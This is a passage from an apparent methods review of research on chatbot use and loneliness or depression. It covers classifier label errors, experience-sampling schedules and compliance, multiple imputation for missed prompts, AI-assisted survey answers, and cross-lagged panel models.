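The "187k histories" in Sehgal and colleagues' title are 187,093 conversations from 766 people, probably nearly the same group of Prolific donors as in their earlier study. Everyone completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. The researchers compared the 195 people who scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for moderate symptoms, with the 571 who scored lower. They gave each person equal weight so that a few heavy users wouldn't dominate the results. In the table, d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

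| Measure | PHQ-8 below 10 | PHQ-8 10 or above | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% | 0.36 |
| Conversations about problems with other people | 2.2% | 4.4% | 0.37 |
| Conversations showing loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% | 0.38 |
| Conversations showing sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.45 |
| Conversations between 23:00 and 04:59 | 9.7% | 14.2% | 0.36 |
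| Conversations seeking support | 5.3% | 11.3% | 0.46 |
| Average disclosure (1–5) | 1.48 | 1.71 | 0.42 |
| Average flattery and agreement (1–5) | 3.83 | 3.86 | 0.08 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. They are moderate, but the absolute numbers are small. In a history of about 100 conversations, the loneliness figures mean roughly one conversation versus two, so a single wrong label matters a great deal. The percentages for seeking support are also higher than they would be across all conversations, because half of the conversations coded for support and disclosure were about health or mental health.

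The researchers call the model-made labels "exploratory" and "unvalidated", and warn against treating them as clinical measures. The night-time result is more solid because it comes from the timestamps, though they can't show whether low mood, a baby or a night shift kept people awake. People with more symptoms also used words like "I" and "me" more often (d = 0.29), and a computer can count these words without interpreting what anyone meant.

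The questionnaire covers two weeks, but the median chat history had 13 active months, and this mismatch could have weakened the comparison. When the researchers used only the last 90 days of chats, the difference in mental-health conversations was similar (3.2% against 6.5%). Each person has only one depression score, so the study cannot show whether their use came before their symptoms.

The logs were poor at identifying which individuals had more symptoms. The best model using only language had an AUROC of 0.591, meaning that it would rank a random person from the higher-symptom group above a random person from the other group 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only about a third of the people it flagged were in the higher-symptom group, which made up a quarter of the sample. This evidence does not support using chat logs to screen people for depression.

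### Surveyed and logged use in Delft

Voncken surveyed 93 people and separately collected ChatGPT exports from 24. To protect privacy, he didn't link the exports to survey answers, so he compared the 24 people who gave exports with 24 survey respondents.

The survey and log groups had similar numbers of sessions on a typical day and similar session lengths. The survey group reported about 2.5 more sessions a week (confidence interval 0 to 4). The groups differed more in how they used ChatGPT. Short paragraphs were 54 percentage points more common as the typical message length in the survey group, while single short sentences were 42 points more common in the logs. Survey respondents named a median of two kinds of task, compared with four in the logs.

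Voncken concludes that people recall how much they use ChatGPT fairly well but forget short exchanges. That is plausible, but comparing two separate groups of 24 people can't establish it, because the donors may have used ChatGPT differently from the other group. Similar medians also don't show that individuals remember accurately, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out, as they can in reports of phone use.

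Some of the difference in tasks may come from errors in the software's labels. A human rater checked 100 exchanges and found 3 that were brainstorming. The software found all 3 but, with a precision of 23%, it also gave that label to about 10 others, overstating brainstorming about fourfold. It missed nearly half of the exchanges about study and exam help, finding only about 15 of 27.

### How wrong labels bias an effect

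Suppose a study covers 1,000 evenings, and participants have a personal conversation with a chatbot on 100 of them. Their loneliness averages 40 on those evenings and 30 on the rest, a true difference of 10 points. A classifier labels the evenings like this (a table of this kind is called a confusion matrix):

| | Labelled personal | Labelled not personal |
|---|---|---|
| Really personal | 60 | 40 |
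| Really not personal | 45 | 855 |

The classifier labels 91.5% of evenings correctly, but only 60 of the 105 evenings it labels personal really are. If loneliness averages 40 on personal evenings and 30 on others, and the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to loneliness, then average loneliness is (60 × 40 + 45 × 30) ÷ 105 = 35.7 on the evenings labeled personal and 30.4 on the other 895. The estimated difference is 5.3 points, about half the true difference of 10.

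Mistakes related to loneliness can push the estimate in either direction, even with exactly the same confusion matrix:

| What the classifier gets wrong | Estimated difference (true value 10) |
|---|---|
| Evenings unrelated to loneliness | 5.3 |
| It misses the loneliest personal evenings (missed ones average 46, caught ones 36) | 2.7 |
| It wrongly flags the loneliest other evenings (average 50) | 14.8 |

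A researcher can't tell from an accuracy figure which row applies. Farahat (2026) found an example of selective misses in 35,618 job adverts in *Who Is the Regression About?*. A language model labelled which jobs were remote. It rarely flagged one wrongly, so the usual check of reading the flagged adverts would have found few errors. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. The estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small. The model tended to miss long adverts that mentioned remote work only once. It could miss a long conversation in the same way if someone mentions their loneliness only near the end.

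Collecting more data doesn't remove this bias, just as it doesn't remove confounding. In tests reported in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), analyses using uncorrected labels found nonexistent effects 30–38% of the time, against an intended 5%. One correction method reduced the rate to 5% with as few as 100 human labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends having experts label 5–10% of the texts.

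For rare kinds of conversation, how researchers choose the sample matters as much as its size. If 1% of conversations are about loneliness, 100 random ones will contain about one. Farahat therefore recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged texts, and reading more of the unflagged ones where misses are most likely. The readers shouldn't see the outcome, so someone checking Ruth's conversations shouldn't know how lonely she said she was. In Farahat's study, seeing the salaries seemed to change how a reader judged which jobs were remote, though the evidence for this was weak.

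Checking labels against the text conflicts with keeping conversations private. The tool in *LLMs as Oracles* gives researchers only the labels, so they can't do this check. One compromise would be to ask participants to label a few of their own sessions.

### When mood and use come from the same words

A worse problem arises if researchers infer someone's mood from the same text they use to measure chatbot use. Suppose Ruth types that she feels alone tonight. One classifier labels the session as companionship and another labels her as lonely. Because the measures of cause and outcome come from the same sentence, companionship and loneliness will be correlated across thousands of sessions even if talking to the chatbot has no effect on anyone.

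This is easy to do by accident. Phang and colleagues' classifier for companionship counts expressions of loneliness as one of its signs. Sehgal and colleagues measured depression separately, with a questionnaire, but their label for self-blame and hopelessness closely resembles some of the questions. The difference on that label was among the largest they found. It may show mainly that people who feel worthless say so both on a questionnaire and to ChatGPT. That is useful for checking the label but isn't much evidence of how they use the chatbot.

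The outcome should therefore come from people's answers to the self-report prompts. This removes the circularity but not the selection effect, because a label that depends on sadness still picks out evenings when people were already sad. Researchers can reduce the selection effect by defining use with features that don't require people to express a feeling, such as the time or length of a conversation, or whether it was about family.

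Labels for the chatbot's warmth have a similar weakness, since a model that reads the whole conversation may rate a reply as warmer because the user sounds upset. Researchers could test for this by having the model rate the same reply after a distressed message and after a neutral one. If the scores differ, the label partly reflects the user's message.

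## Asking about feelings during the day and keeping people answering

None of Ruth's three daily prompts came between her quarrel and her evening chatbot session, but a different schedule might have included one then. Researchers have to decide when to send prompts and what to ask. They also need a plan for ignored prompts, because those may come at the moments that matter most.

### When to send the prompts

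Researchers can ask for reports at fixed times, at random times or after particular events. *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment* gives typical examples, such as a diary at the same time each day, a prompt at a random moment in every three- or four-hour window, and a report that smokers start themselves after each cigarette.

Prompts at fixed times give evenly spaced ratings, but people can plan around them, and the ratings always come from the same parts of the daily routine. Prompts at random times within set blocks avoid most of these problems. Kuczynski divided the day into five blocks of two and a half hours and sent one prompt at a random moment in each, at least two hours after the previous one, for 14 days. Participants had 90 minutes to answer. They completed 44% of the questionnaires within five minutes and 90% within 45 minutes.

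Ninety minutes is too long to leave a prompt open in a chatbot study. If Ruth received a prompt at 18:20, she could finish her evening session before answering at 19:30, and a rating meant to come before the session would come after it. Researchers should probably close the prompt after 20 or 30 minutes, even if they lose some answers.

Prompting people right after each chatbot session helps capture their mood, which can change within minutes, but a study also needs ratings from other times for comparison. The weakness of Deng and colleagues' companion chatbot study was that it had none. Suppose Ruth's loneliness averages 45 out of 100 after sessions. That would be good news if she averaged 60 on similar evenings without the chatbot and bad news if she averaged 30, but researchers who ask only after sessions can't tell which is true.

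Asking people how they feel before each session, as well as after it, helps only partly. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 people used a companion chatbot for 14 days and rated how they felt before and after its guidance in a total of 1,093 sessions. They felt more positive afterwards, but they could open the chatbot whenever something happened to them, and the upset from a bad event often fades by itself. To find out how much the chatbot contributed, the researchers would have needed ratings from equally upsetting moments when people didn't use it.

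The best schedule probably has most prompts at random times and some after sessions. If the app prompts Ruth at 19:25 on Tuesday because a session has just ended, it should also prompt her at about 19:25 on some evenings when she hasn't had a session. It should follow up only a random selection of sessions, or she may learn that opening the chatbot brings a questionnaire and open it less. Prompting after sessions requires a live record of use, such as one from a browser extension or a research chat interface. Researchers who rely on exported logs can't do this, but some of their random prompts will fall shortly after sessions by chance.

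Researchers can also send prompts when people unlock their phones. In *Effect of experience sampling schedules on response rate and recall accuracy*, a three-week study of 20 people, this schedule produced more answers than the others, and more accurate answers about phone use. A larger experiment, *Side Effects of Experience-Sampling Protocols*, suggests that the prompt shouldn't appear immediately after unlocking. It randomised how 395 people received prompts for four weeks. People answered more often when the prompts were only indirectly tied to unlocking, although they took longer to answer. The feelings they reported did not differ between schedules.

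Prompting people when they unlock their phones is still risky in a chatbot study. People often unlock a phone to use it, perhaps to open the chatbot, so the prompts would cluster just before sessions and miss the hours when the phone was not in use.

The number of prompts to send each day depends partly on the time lag a study is meant to detect. *Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data in Youth Ecological Momentary Assessment*, a 2025 meta-analysis covering 17,441 children and teenagers, found a median of four prompts a day for ten days. Ten days is short for studying chatbot use, because someone who has a personal conversation with a chatbot one evening in five will have two such evenings in that time, compared with five or six in four weeks. Four or five prompts a day for a month would therefore be more useful than ten a day for two weeks.

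### What to ask in each prompt

Questions about feelings should refer to the present moment, while questions about events have to cover the time since the previous prompt. These are some possible questions:

| Topic | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | "I feel lonely" | 0 (not at all) to 100 (very much so) |
| Loneliness, scored in reverse | "I feel close to people" | 0 to 100 |
| Mood | "I feel down" | 0 to 100 |
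| Company | "Are you alone or with others right now?" | Alone or with others |
| Urge | "Right now I want to talk to a chatbot" | 0 to 100 |
| Events | "Since 15:04, have you argued with anyone or had bad news?" | Yes or no, and roughly when |
| Other chatbots | "Since 15:04, have you used a chatbot whose history you aren't sharing?" | Yes or no |

The questions on loneliness, mood and company come from Kuczynski. The others are suggestions that would need testing. They give a clock time because "since the last prompt" is ambiguous when someone has missed a prompt. If Ruth ignored the 15:00 prompt, she might answer at 21:00 about the past six hours or the past eleven.

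A question about whether participants are alone or with others needs to define both terms. Kuczynski told participants that a video call counted as being with others and that being in a separate room from the rest of the household counted as being alone. A chatbot study must also tell participants that a chatbot doesn't count as company, because someone talking to a companion chatbot might well answer "with others".

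People can learn to give false answers to avoid follow-up questions. If a participant gets five more questions every time she reports an argument, she may stop reporting arguments. Kuczynski avoided this by showing everyone the same number of questions. People who had not socialised since the previous prompt marked the follow-up questions as not applicable.

Kuczynski measured loneliness with 12 items and depressed mood with 11. Their within-person reliabilities were 0.86 and 0.89, so about 86% of the moment-to-moment variation in the loneliness score reflected what the items had in common rather than quirks of single questions. The between-person reliabilities were higher, at 0.95 and 0.96. Differences in loneliness between people are easier to measure than the hour-to-hour changes in one person's loneliness that a within-person study depends on.

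Those figures don't apply to a study that uses only the item "I feel lonely". If all 12 items were equally good, the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts reliability from the number of items, would give a within-person reliability of about 0.34 for one item, 0.61 for three and 0.72 for five. Random error in the final rating mainly makes an estimate less precise, but random error in the afternoon rating also biases it, because adjusting for a poor measure of earlier loneliness removes only part of the selection effect.

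Asking all 12 questions every time would create a different problem. In an experiment that randomised people to shorter or longer questionnaires, mood ratings varied less from one prompt to the next among those given longer ones, although they didn't answer fewer prompts or feel more burdened. They may have begun to answer without much thought, and a study of within-person changes needs to capture variation between prompts.

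Kuczynski compromised by showing five of the 12 loneliness items at each prompt. "I feel lonely" always appeared, and the app chose the other four at random. Every pair of items appeared together at some prompts, so the researchers could work out how the items were related and estimate the missing answers.

The urge to use a chatbot is harder to measure because there is no established momentary scale for it. Addiction researchers already ask about craving and mood in the same short surveys, as in *Implementing real-time assessments of substance use cravings, triggers, and mood*, and their questions would be a reasonable model. Any new item should be piloted first, because if most people answer 0 every time, researchers can't use it to learn what makes the urge rise or fall. *Understanding Ecological-Momentary-Assessment Data* (Siepe, Rieble and colleagues, 2025) is a tutorial on checking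 how such items perform.

### Measuring dependence every week

Asking people during the day whether they feel an urge to talk to a chatbot doesn't measure dependence. Someone might want to talk to one on a dull evening and be happy without it. A person who depends heavily on one may hardly notice an urge, because they open it as soon as they feel like it. A weekly questionnaire gives people more to judge by, since on most days they may have no occasion to miss the chatbot.

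Choosing the questionnaire is difficult. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Participants described AI dependence in their own words, said whether they felt dependent, and then answered items from existing scales. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent, but their average score on every dependence scale was on the "disagree" side.

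| Item | Scale | Median, self-described dependent | Median, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I rely too much on AI chatbots" | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbot" | 1–4 | 3 | 1 |
| "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available" | 1–5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" | 1–5 | 1 | 1 |

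When these young adults wrote about dependence, they described turning to a chatbot before anything else, using it for everything, and relying on it for learning, decisions and emotional problems. One participant felt unable to make a decision without talking to a chatbot first. Others said their skills were fading. Much of this has little to do with emotional attachment, and only five of the 74 participants used chatbots for companionship.

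The scales can still help rank people or follow changes over time, because people who felt more dependent agreed more with these items, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.50. The results mainly cast doubt on using the scales' midpoints to decide who is dependent. They also come from general-purpose chatbot users, so the items about emotional dependence might fit devoted Character.AI users much better.

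Self-described dependent users typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. The dependent users' use had also increased more. Session length didn't differ significantly between the groups, but Milton and colleagues only counted differences larger than 0.7 standard deviations, so they would not have counted a moderate one. Researchers with chat logs can measure frequency, changes in use and session length without asking users.

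A weekly questionnaire should measure emotional dependence separately from practical reliance. It could keep the item about feeling uneasy without the chatbot and add questions based on what young adults describe, such as whether they asked a chatbot before trying to think a problem through. Researchers shouldn't combine the two into one score, because a student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT and a widower who can't sleep without talking to it have different problems.

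### How many prompts people answer

*Ecological momentary assessment* (Wrzus and Neubauer, 2022), the largest meta-analysis of compliance, covered 477 articles and 677,536 participants. On average, studies sent six prompts a day for seven days, and people answered 79% of them. People answered a larger share of prompts in studies that paid them, but the number of prompts made no clear difference.

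Later compliance figures are mostly similar or lower. *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology*, a 2026 meta-analysis of young people with mental health problems, reported average compliance of 74.4%. The 626 European adults in *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults* (2026) answered only 63.4% of prompts. They received about 11 a day, some at random and others when a fitness tracker detected that they had been sitting or walking for a while. They answered less at weekends, in the afternoon and in the evening. This is a problem for a chatbot study if people have their personal conversations in the evening.

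Reviews disagree about whether compliance, the share of prompts that participants answer, is lower in longer or more demanding studies. Ottenstein and Werner (2021), in *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies*, examined 488 studies and found lower compliance in those with more days and more prompts in total. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that neither study length nor the number of daily prompts predicted compliance. *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research* (2025) found that compliance differed with the number of daily prompts when it grouped studies into bands by that number, but not when it used the exact number.

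These comparisons have the same problem as comparisons between heavy and light chatbot users, because the studies also differ in other ways. Researchers who send many prompts a day tend to run shorter studies (a correlation of −0.40 in the 2025 meta-analysis of children and teenagers), and they may pay more when they expect people to drop out. Experiments that randomised how often people received prompts are better evidence. In those experiments, people who received more prompts felt more burdened but answered about the same share of them.

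In Howard and Lamb's *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study* (2023), undergraduates answered 88.9% of prompts at the start and 70% by the end. They received $1 for each completed survey. Two surprise $5 gift cards, given after about five and ten weeks, didn't help.

Payment seems worthwhile, but it isn't clear how much to pay. Howard and Lamb report that in Wrzus and Neubauer's meta-analysis, compliance averaged 82.2% in studies that paid money and 76.2% in those that offered nothing. The difference may be larger in long studies. Howard and Lamb describe one lasting 35 to 62 days in which students who received only course credit answered 32.8% of prompts, compared with 76.7% for those who received money. But Ottenstein and Werner found that the amount paid made no difference.

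How researchers structure payment may matter as well. Kuczynski paid $1 per prompt and $30 extra for answering at least 90%, and participants answered 92%, even though all of them had symptoms of depression. In *A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media* (2025), adolescents completed 82.8% of daily diaries over 100 days. They earned €1 for each diary, a bonus for reaching 100, and another for completing 14 in a row in the middle of the study. The study also held a weekly raffle based on the previous week's compliance. Neither study randomised its payments, so we don't know which part worked. In a chatbot study with five prompts a day for four weeks, paying $1 per prompt would cost $140 per person.

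Most people don't seem to mind taking part. In a 40-day diary study of 2,816 adults, 74.7% found the diaries beneficial in general and 83.9% were willing to take part in similar research again. While 21.7% felt that taking part had helped with their mental health problems, 11.7% felt it had made their problems worse. These participants filled in one diary a day, so people prompted five times a day may be less positive. People who hated it may also have dropped out before giving their opinion.

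People more often miss diary entries because they are busy than because they lack motivation. *Measuring psychopathology as it unfolds in daily life* reports that participants completed 88.5% of their diaries and rated the burden at 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. When asked why they had missed one, 52% said they were doing something they didn't want to interrupt, while 11% said they couldn't motivate themselves. People might also not want to interrupt a long conversation with a chatbot.

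### Why 90% compliance can mislead

Suppose a participant receives 100 prompts to rate their loneliness from 0 to 10. Eighty come at ordinary times, when their loneliness averages 3. Twenty come on evenings with a chatbot session, when their loneliness is 8 at ten of the prompts and 4 at the other ten. Their loneliness therefore averages 6 on chatbot evenings, 3 points higher than at other times.

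Now suppose the participant ignores all ten prompts on the loneliest evenings, being too upset to answer or too absorbed in the conversation.

| | All prompts answered | Ten loneliest missed |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 100% | 90% |
| Average at other times | 3 | 3 |
| Average on chatbot evenings | 6 | 4 |
| Difference | 3 | 1 |

Two-thirds of the difference has disappeared, even with a compliance rate of 90%, which would delight most researchers. If the participant had instead missed the ten evenings at 4, compliance would still be 90% but the difference would grow to 5. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the missing answers matter.

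Missing answers can also distort comparisons between people. In *Overcoming compliance bias in self-report studies*, Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues describe a "compliance bias", in which people who answer more often have more influence on the results. If contented people answer 95% of prompts and lonely people answer half, an analysis that pools the answers will mostly describe contented people.

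### Using the log when a prompt goes unanswered

In most experience-sampling studies, researchers know almost nothing about what someone was doing when they missed a prompt. With a chat log, they can see whether the person was using the chatbot, for how long, and what they were talking about. They can start by calculating compliance separately for prompts near a chatbot session and for the rest. In the example, compliance is 90% overall, but 50% on chatbot evenings and 100% otherwise.

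Reiter and Schoedel (2023), in *Never miss a beep*, did something similar with phone sensors. They sent 592 people in Germany 26,750 prompts in total and used 402 variables to predict which ones would be answered. The predictions were better than chance, so the missing answers were not completely random. The most useful predictor was how often a person had answered earlier prompts, followed by where they were. Reiter (2025), in *New Approaches to Methodological ESM Research*, reports that people were more likely to answer at home, at work or on public transport.

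Whether researchers can correct for missing answers depends on why they are missing. If the app crashes at random, the remaining answers are fewer but unbiased. If people miss more prompts during long conversations, but are equally lonely in similar conversations whether or not they answer, researchers can use the log to correct the bias. Statisticians call this "missing at random", even though the missing answers follow a pattern. If people miss prompts because they are at their loneliest, and nothing in the log or their other answers reveals this, researchers cannot correct the bias from the data alone.

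Multiple imputation is the usual correction when answers are missing at random. It works like this:

1. Using the answered prompts, build a model that predicts loneliness from the chat log, the time of day, the person's usual level, and their ratings before and after.
2. For each missed prompt, draw a plausible rating from the model, including random variation, so that the filled-in ratings are as scattered as real ones.
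3. Repeat this to create, say, 20 complete datasets, and run the main analysis on each.
4. Average the 20 estimates. If W is the average squared standard error and B is the variance of the estimates across the m datasets, the total variance is W + (1 + 1/m)B.

The B term increases the uncertainty of the result when the imputed datasets differ, as they should if much of the data is missing. Kuczynski used 20 imputed datasets to fill in both missed prompts and items the app had deliberately left out.

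In the example, a model that uses only whether there was a chatbot session would give the missed evenings ratings of about 4, like the answered chatbot evenings, and the difference would stay at 1. Suppose the log shows long conversations about personal problems on all ten missed evenings and on two of the answered ones. Loneliness averaged 7 on those two answered evenings. A model that used this information would fill in ratings of about 7 for the missed evenings. The average for chatbot evenings would rise to 5.5 and the difference to 2.5, much closer to the true value of 3.

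This estimate would be unreliable because it depends on only two evenings. A real study could also use data from other participants, provided that long personal conversations are associated with similar levels of loneliness in different people. The method still assumes that Ruth is no lonelier during long conversations when she ignores a prompt than when she answers one, which could easily be false.

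A sensitivity analysis tests how much the assumption matters. Researchers add or subtract a fixed amount from every filled-in rating and see how the result changes. In the example, each point added to the ten missed evenings raises the average for chatbot evenings by half a point:

| Assumed average on the missed evenings | Difference between chatbot evenings and other times |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
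| 4 | 1 |
| 7 (from the imputation) | 2.5 |
| 8 (the truth) | 3 |

The difference would disappear only if the person were less lonely on the missed evenings than at ordinary times, which seems unlikely for someone having a long conversation about personal problems. Researchers could therefore be fairly confident that the person was lonelier on chatbot evenings, but not about how much lonelier or whether the chatbot was the cause.

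The log helps less when Ruth misses a prompt while away from the chatbot. If it is blank at 18:00, she might have been driving, asleep or arguing with someone. The next prompt could ask why she missed the last one and how lonely she felt then. Her memory of an hour ago would be less accurate than a rating at the time, but researchers could use it to choose sensible values for the sensitivity analysis.

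### When the questions change people

Asking people how they feel five times a day may change how they feel, an effect researchers call reactivity. März, de Vries and colleagues (2025) studied experience sampling as an intervention in itself, reasoning that regular surveys can help young people understand their changing emotions. Some people in the 40-day diary study said they felt better or worse for taking part, which also suggests reactivity, although they were judging the effect themselves.

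Prompts could also change how much people use a chatbot. A question about the urge to talk to one might create the urge, and answering any prompt means picking up the phone. Researchers can test for this by using the chat log to compare how many chatbot sessions begin in the 15 minutes before and after each prompt. If prompts arrive at random times and many more sessions begin afterwards, the prompts are probably causing the extra sessions. Researchers could also give the urge question to a random half of the participants and compare how much the two halves use the chatbot.

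If everyone reacts to the questions in the same way, comparisons between one person's evenings may still be valid. The problem is worse if people react differently after using the chatbot. For example, someone who has just told a chatbot about a quarrel may feel worse when a questionnaire asks about arguments, while someone who spent the evening at the cinema just answers "no".

### Careless answers and answers from a chatbot

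Paying people for each prompt they answer rewards them even if they don't read the questions. Someone who leaves every slider at 50 will appear to have a stable mood, so careless answers tend to hide within-person changes. Researchers can look for questionnaires finished implausibly fast, identical answers to every item, and contradictions such as high ratings for both "I feel isolated from others" and "I feel close to people". Kuczynski screened for contradictions before the study began, turning away applicants who said they never heard voices when alone but heard voices talking to each other nearly every day.

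It is better to choose the rules for excluding answers before looking at the results, and to check whether the results change without the exclusions. Excluding people only because their ratings don't vary could remove very lonely people who really do have the same low mood at every prompt.

Participants may also ask a chatbot to answer for them. In the study of Prolific workers published in October 2026, Sehgal and colleagues matched the times in donated ChatGPT histories to 712,930 submissions to research tasks by 408 weekly ChatGPT users. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1.00% of the submissions (confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%), and the researchers detected no increase over more than three years. But 68% of the workers had done so at least once. When the researchers asked a broader sample, which included people who seldom used ChatGPT, only 11% said they had ever used AI for a Prolific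 study.

The 21 workers who relied on ChatGPT most often, about 5% of the group, produced 64% of the assisted submissions. Multiple-choice questions and rating scales do little to prevent this use of ChatGPT, because 53% of assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers. In 55% of assisted submissions, ChatGPT answered subjective or personal questions, such as questions about people's attitudes and preferences.

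Even at a rate of 1%, AI answers are a particular concern in a chatbot study. Workers who used ChatGPT more were more likely to use it for research tasks, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation increase in daily use. AI answers would therefore be most common among the heavy users whose loneliness the study is meant to measure. If the chatbot gave them all similar, moderate ratings, heavy users would look more alike than they are.

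Participants are probably less likely to use a chatbot to answer short prompts than long questionnaires. Moving a slider takes a couple of seconds, and asking ChatGPT where to put it takes longer. Sehgal and colleagues also found more AI assistance on longer tasks. The weekly dependence questionnaire is therefore at greater risk than the daily prompts, and researchers should keep it short.

Researchers can use the chat log to check whether participants had the chatbot answer a questionnaire. They can look for messages sent while the participant was filling it in, then read them to see whether they contain its questions. The timing alone isn't enough, because of the 12,564 submissions during which workers sent ChatGPT a message, only 57% involved AI-supplied answers. The messages sent during the rest may have been about something else. The log also wouldn't show answers from a different chatbot,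 or from an AI agent that completed the questionnaire.

Researchers seldom deter AI-assisted answers by refusing to pay for them. Of the submissions in which workers had used ChatGPT despite an explicit ban, 60 had received a payment decision, and all 60 were paid. Withholding payment could backfire in a study that depends on donated logs, because participants could delete the incriminating conversations before sharing their history. It would be better to ask people for their own answers, explain why this matters, and exclude AI-assisted answers but still pay for them.

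## Modelling which came first

Researchers can use a time-ordered record of each person's chatbot use and ratings to examine whether heavier use than usual tends to come before loneliness or after it. Psychologists have argued for more than a decade about several models for this question. The choice matters because two models can produce different estimates from the same data, sometimes with opposite signs.

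### The cross-lagged panel model

The traditional choice is the cross-lagged panel model. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, cites a review of 270 articles that looked for effects in both directions between two variables, and more than 90% of the models in them were of this kind. It consists of two regressions:

yᵢₜ = α + βyᵢ₍ₜ₋₁₎ + γxᵢ₍ₜ₋₁₎ + dᵢₜ

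xᵢₜ = α′ + β′xᵢ₍ₜ₋₁₎ + γ′yᵢ₍ₜ₋₁₎ + d′ᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is person i's loneliness at time t, xᵢₜ is their chatbot use, and t − 1 is the previous measurement. α and α′ are constants. β is the carry-over in loneliness, meaning how strongly loneliness at one time predicts loneliness at the next, and β′ is the carry-over in use. The cross-lagged effects are γ, which links earlier use to later loneliness among people who started out equally lonely, and γ′, which links earlier loneliness to later use. The d terms are the variation that the other terms don't explain. If γ is clearly above zero and γ′ is not, a researcher might conclude that use leads to loneliness.

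That conclusion can be wrong even when nothing affects anything. Suppose 60% of the variation in both use and loneliness comes from stable differences between people, and these stable levels correlate at 0.5, perhaps because people who live alone are lonelier and also use chatbots more. The rest is random from day to day. Use and loneliness then correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on any pair of days, and one day's loneliness correlates with the next day's at 0.6. With both variables measured in standard deviations, the model gives

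γ = (0.3 − 0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.3²) = 0.13.

The true value is zero, and the error arises because Monday's rating is a poor guide to how lonely someone usually is. If a heavy user and a light user both rate their loneliness at 40 on Monday, the heavy user is more likely to be a lonely person having a good day. By Tuesday her loneliness has risen to its usual level, and the rise appears in the model as an effect of her chatbot use. The same calculation gives 0.13 for γ′, so the researcher would also report a vicious circle. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (Marttila, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmarks under which 0.12 counts as a large effect in this family of models.

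Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, made this problem widely known. They showed that stable traits can mislead researchers about whether an effect exists, which direction is stronger, and whether the effect is positive or negative. Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, simulated data under what he considered realistic assumptions and found that the model was very likely to produce false effects and sometimes underestimated real ones.

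The model does no better on real data. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* applied it to random pairs of moderately correlated variables from a large longitudinal study. It found a significant "causal" effect in 98% of the pairs, and the median effect was larger than the median in the published literature. Some of those variables may really affect each other, but a test that comes out positive 98% of the time can't tell us much about chatbots. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* relied on this model, so stable differences between students may explain some of its results.

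### Giving each person a usual level

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman proposed splitting each measurement into parts before looking for effects over time:

yᵢₜ = μₜ + Tᵢ + y*ᵢₜ

μₜ is the average loneliness of everyone at time t, Tᵢ is how far person i's usual level lies above or below that average, and y*ᵢₜ is the person's departure from their usual level at that moment. Chatbot use has the same three parts. The researcher then fits the cross-lagged regression to the departures alone:

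y*ᵢₜ = βy*ᵢ₍ₜ₋₁₎ + γx*ᵢ₍ₜ₋₁₎ + dᵢₜ

This is the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. Its γ measures whether, within a person, using the chatbot more than usual predicts being lonelier than usual at the next measurement. In the example above, γ would correctly be about zero.

The change can greatly affect the results. Usami fitted both models to six rounds of data on how much smoking 4,671 American adolescents saw in films and how much they smoked. The cross-lagged effects differed between the models in size, significance and sign. The random-intercept model fitted better, but its estimates had larger standard errors because it uses only the changes within each person.

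It also needs at least three measurements per person, and 39% of the studies in the review that Usami cites had only two. A month of self-report prompts easily provides enough.

### What the usual level hides

Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2022), in *A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects*, agree that the older model gives biased results when researchers have missed a confounder. But their simulations show that the random-intercept model depends heavily on its own assumptions and is biased when these fail. According to Usami, they also object that looking only at departures from a person's usual level leaves out whatever explains why people differ, which may be what the researcher wanted to know.

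Slow effects are a problem here too, because most of a gradual rise in Ruth's usual loneliness would end up in Tᵢ, just as it would in her personal average. A short study makes this worse. If 99% of a departure from normal remains each day, 87% of it is still there after two weeks, so a slow decline would look like a personality trait. *A note on the occurrence of the illusory between-person component* (Robitzsch and Lüdtke, 2024) discusses misleading stable components of this kind.

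There is also a more technical disagreement about how traits work. In the random-intercept model, shyness adds the same amount to Ruth's loneliness at every rating and has no part in the carry-over. Economists more often use a dynamic panel model, which puts the trait inside the regression:

yᵢₜ = αₜ + Aᵢ + βyᵢ₍ₜ₋₁₎ + γxᵢ₍ₜ₋₁₎ + dᵢₜ

αₜ is a constant for each time and Aᵢ is the push that person i's traits give to their loneliness at every step. Each push partly carries over to the next step, so the pushes accumulate. If Aᵢ is 2 points and β is 0.5, the trait contributes 2 points at first, then 3, then 3.5, and eventually settles at 4.

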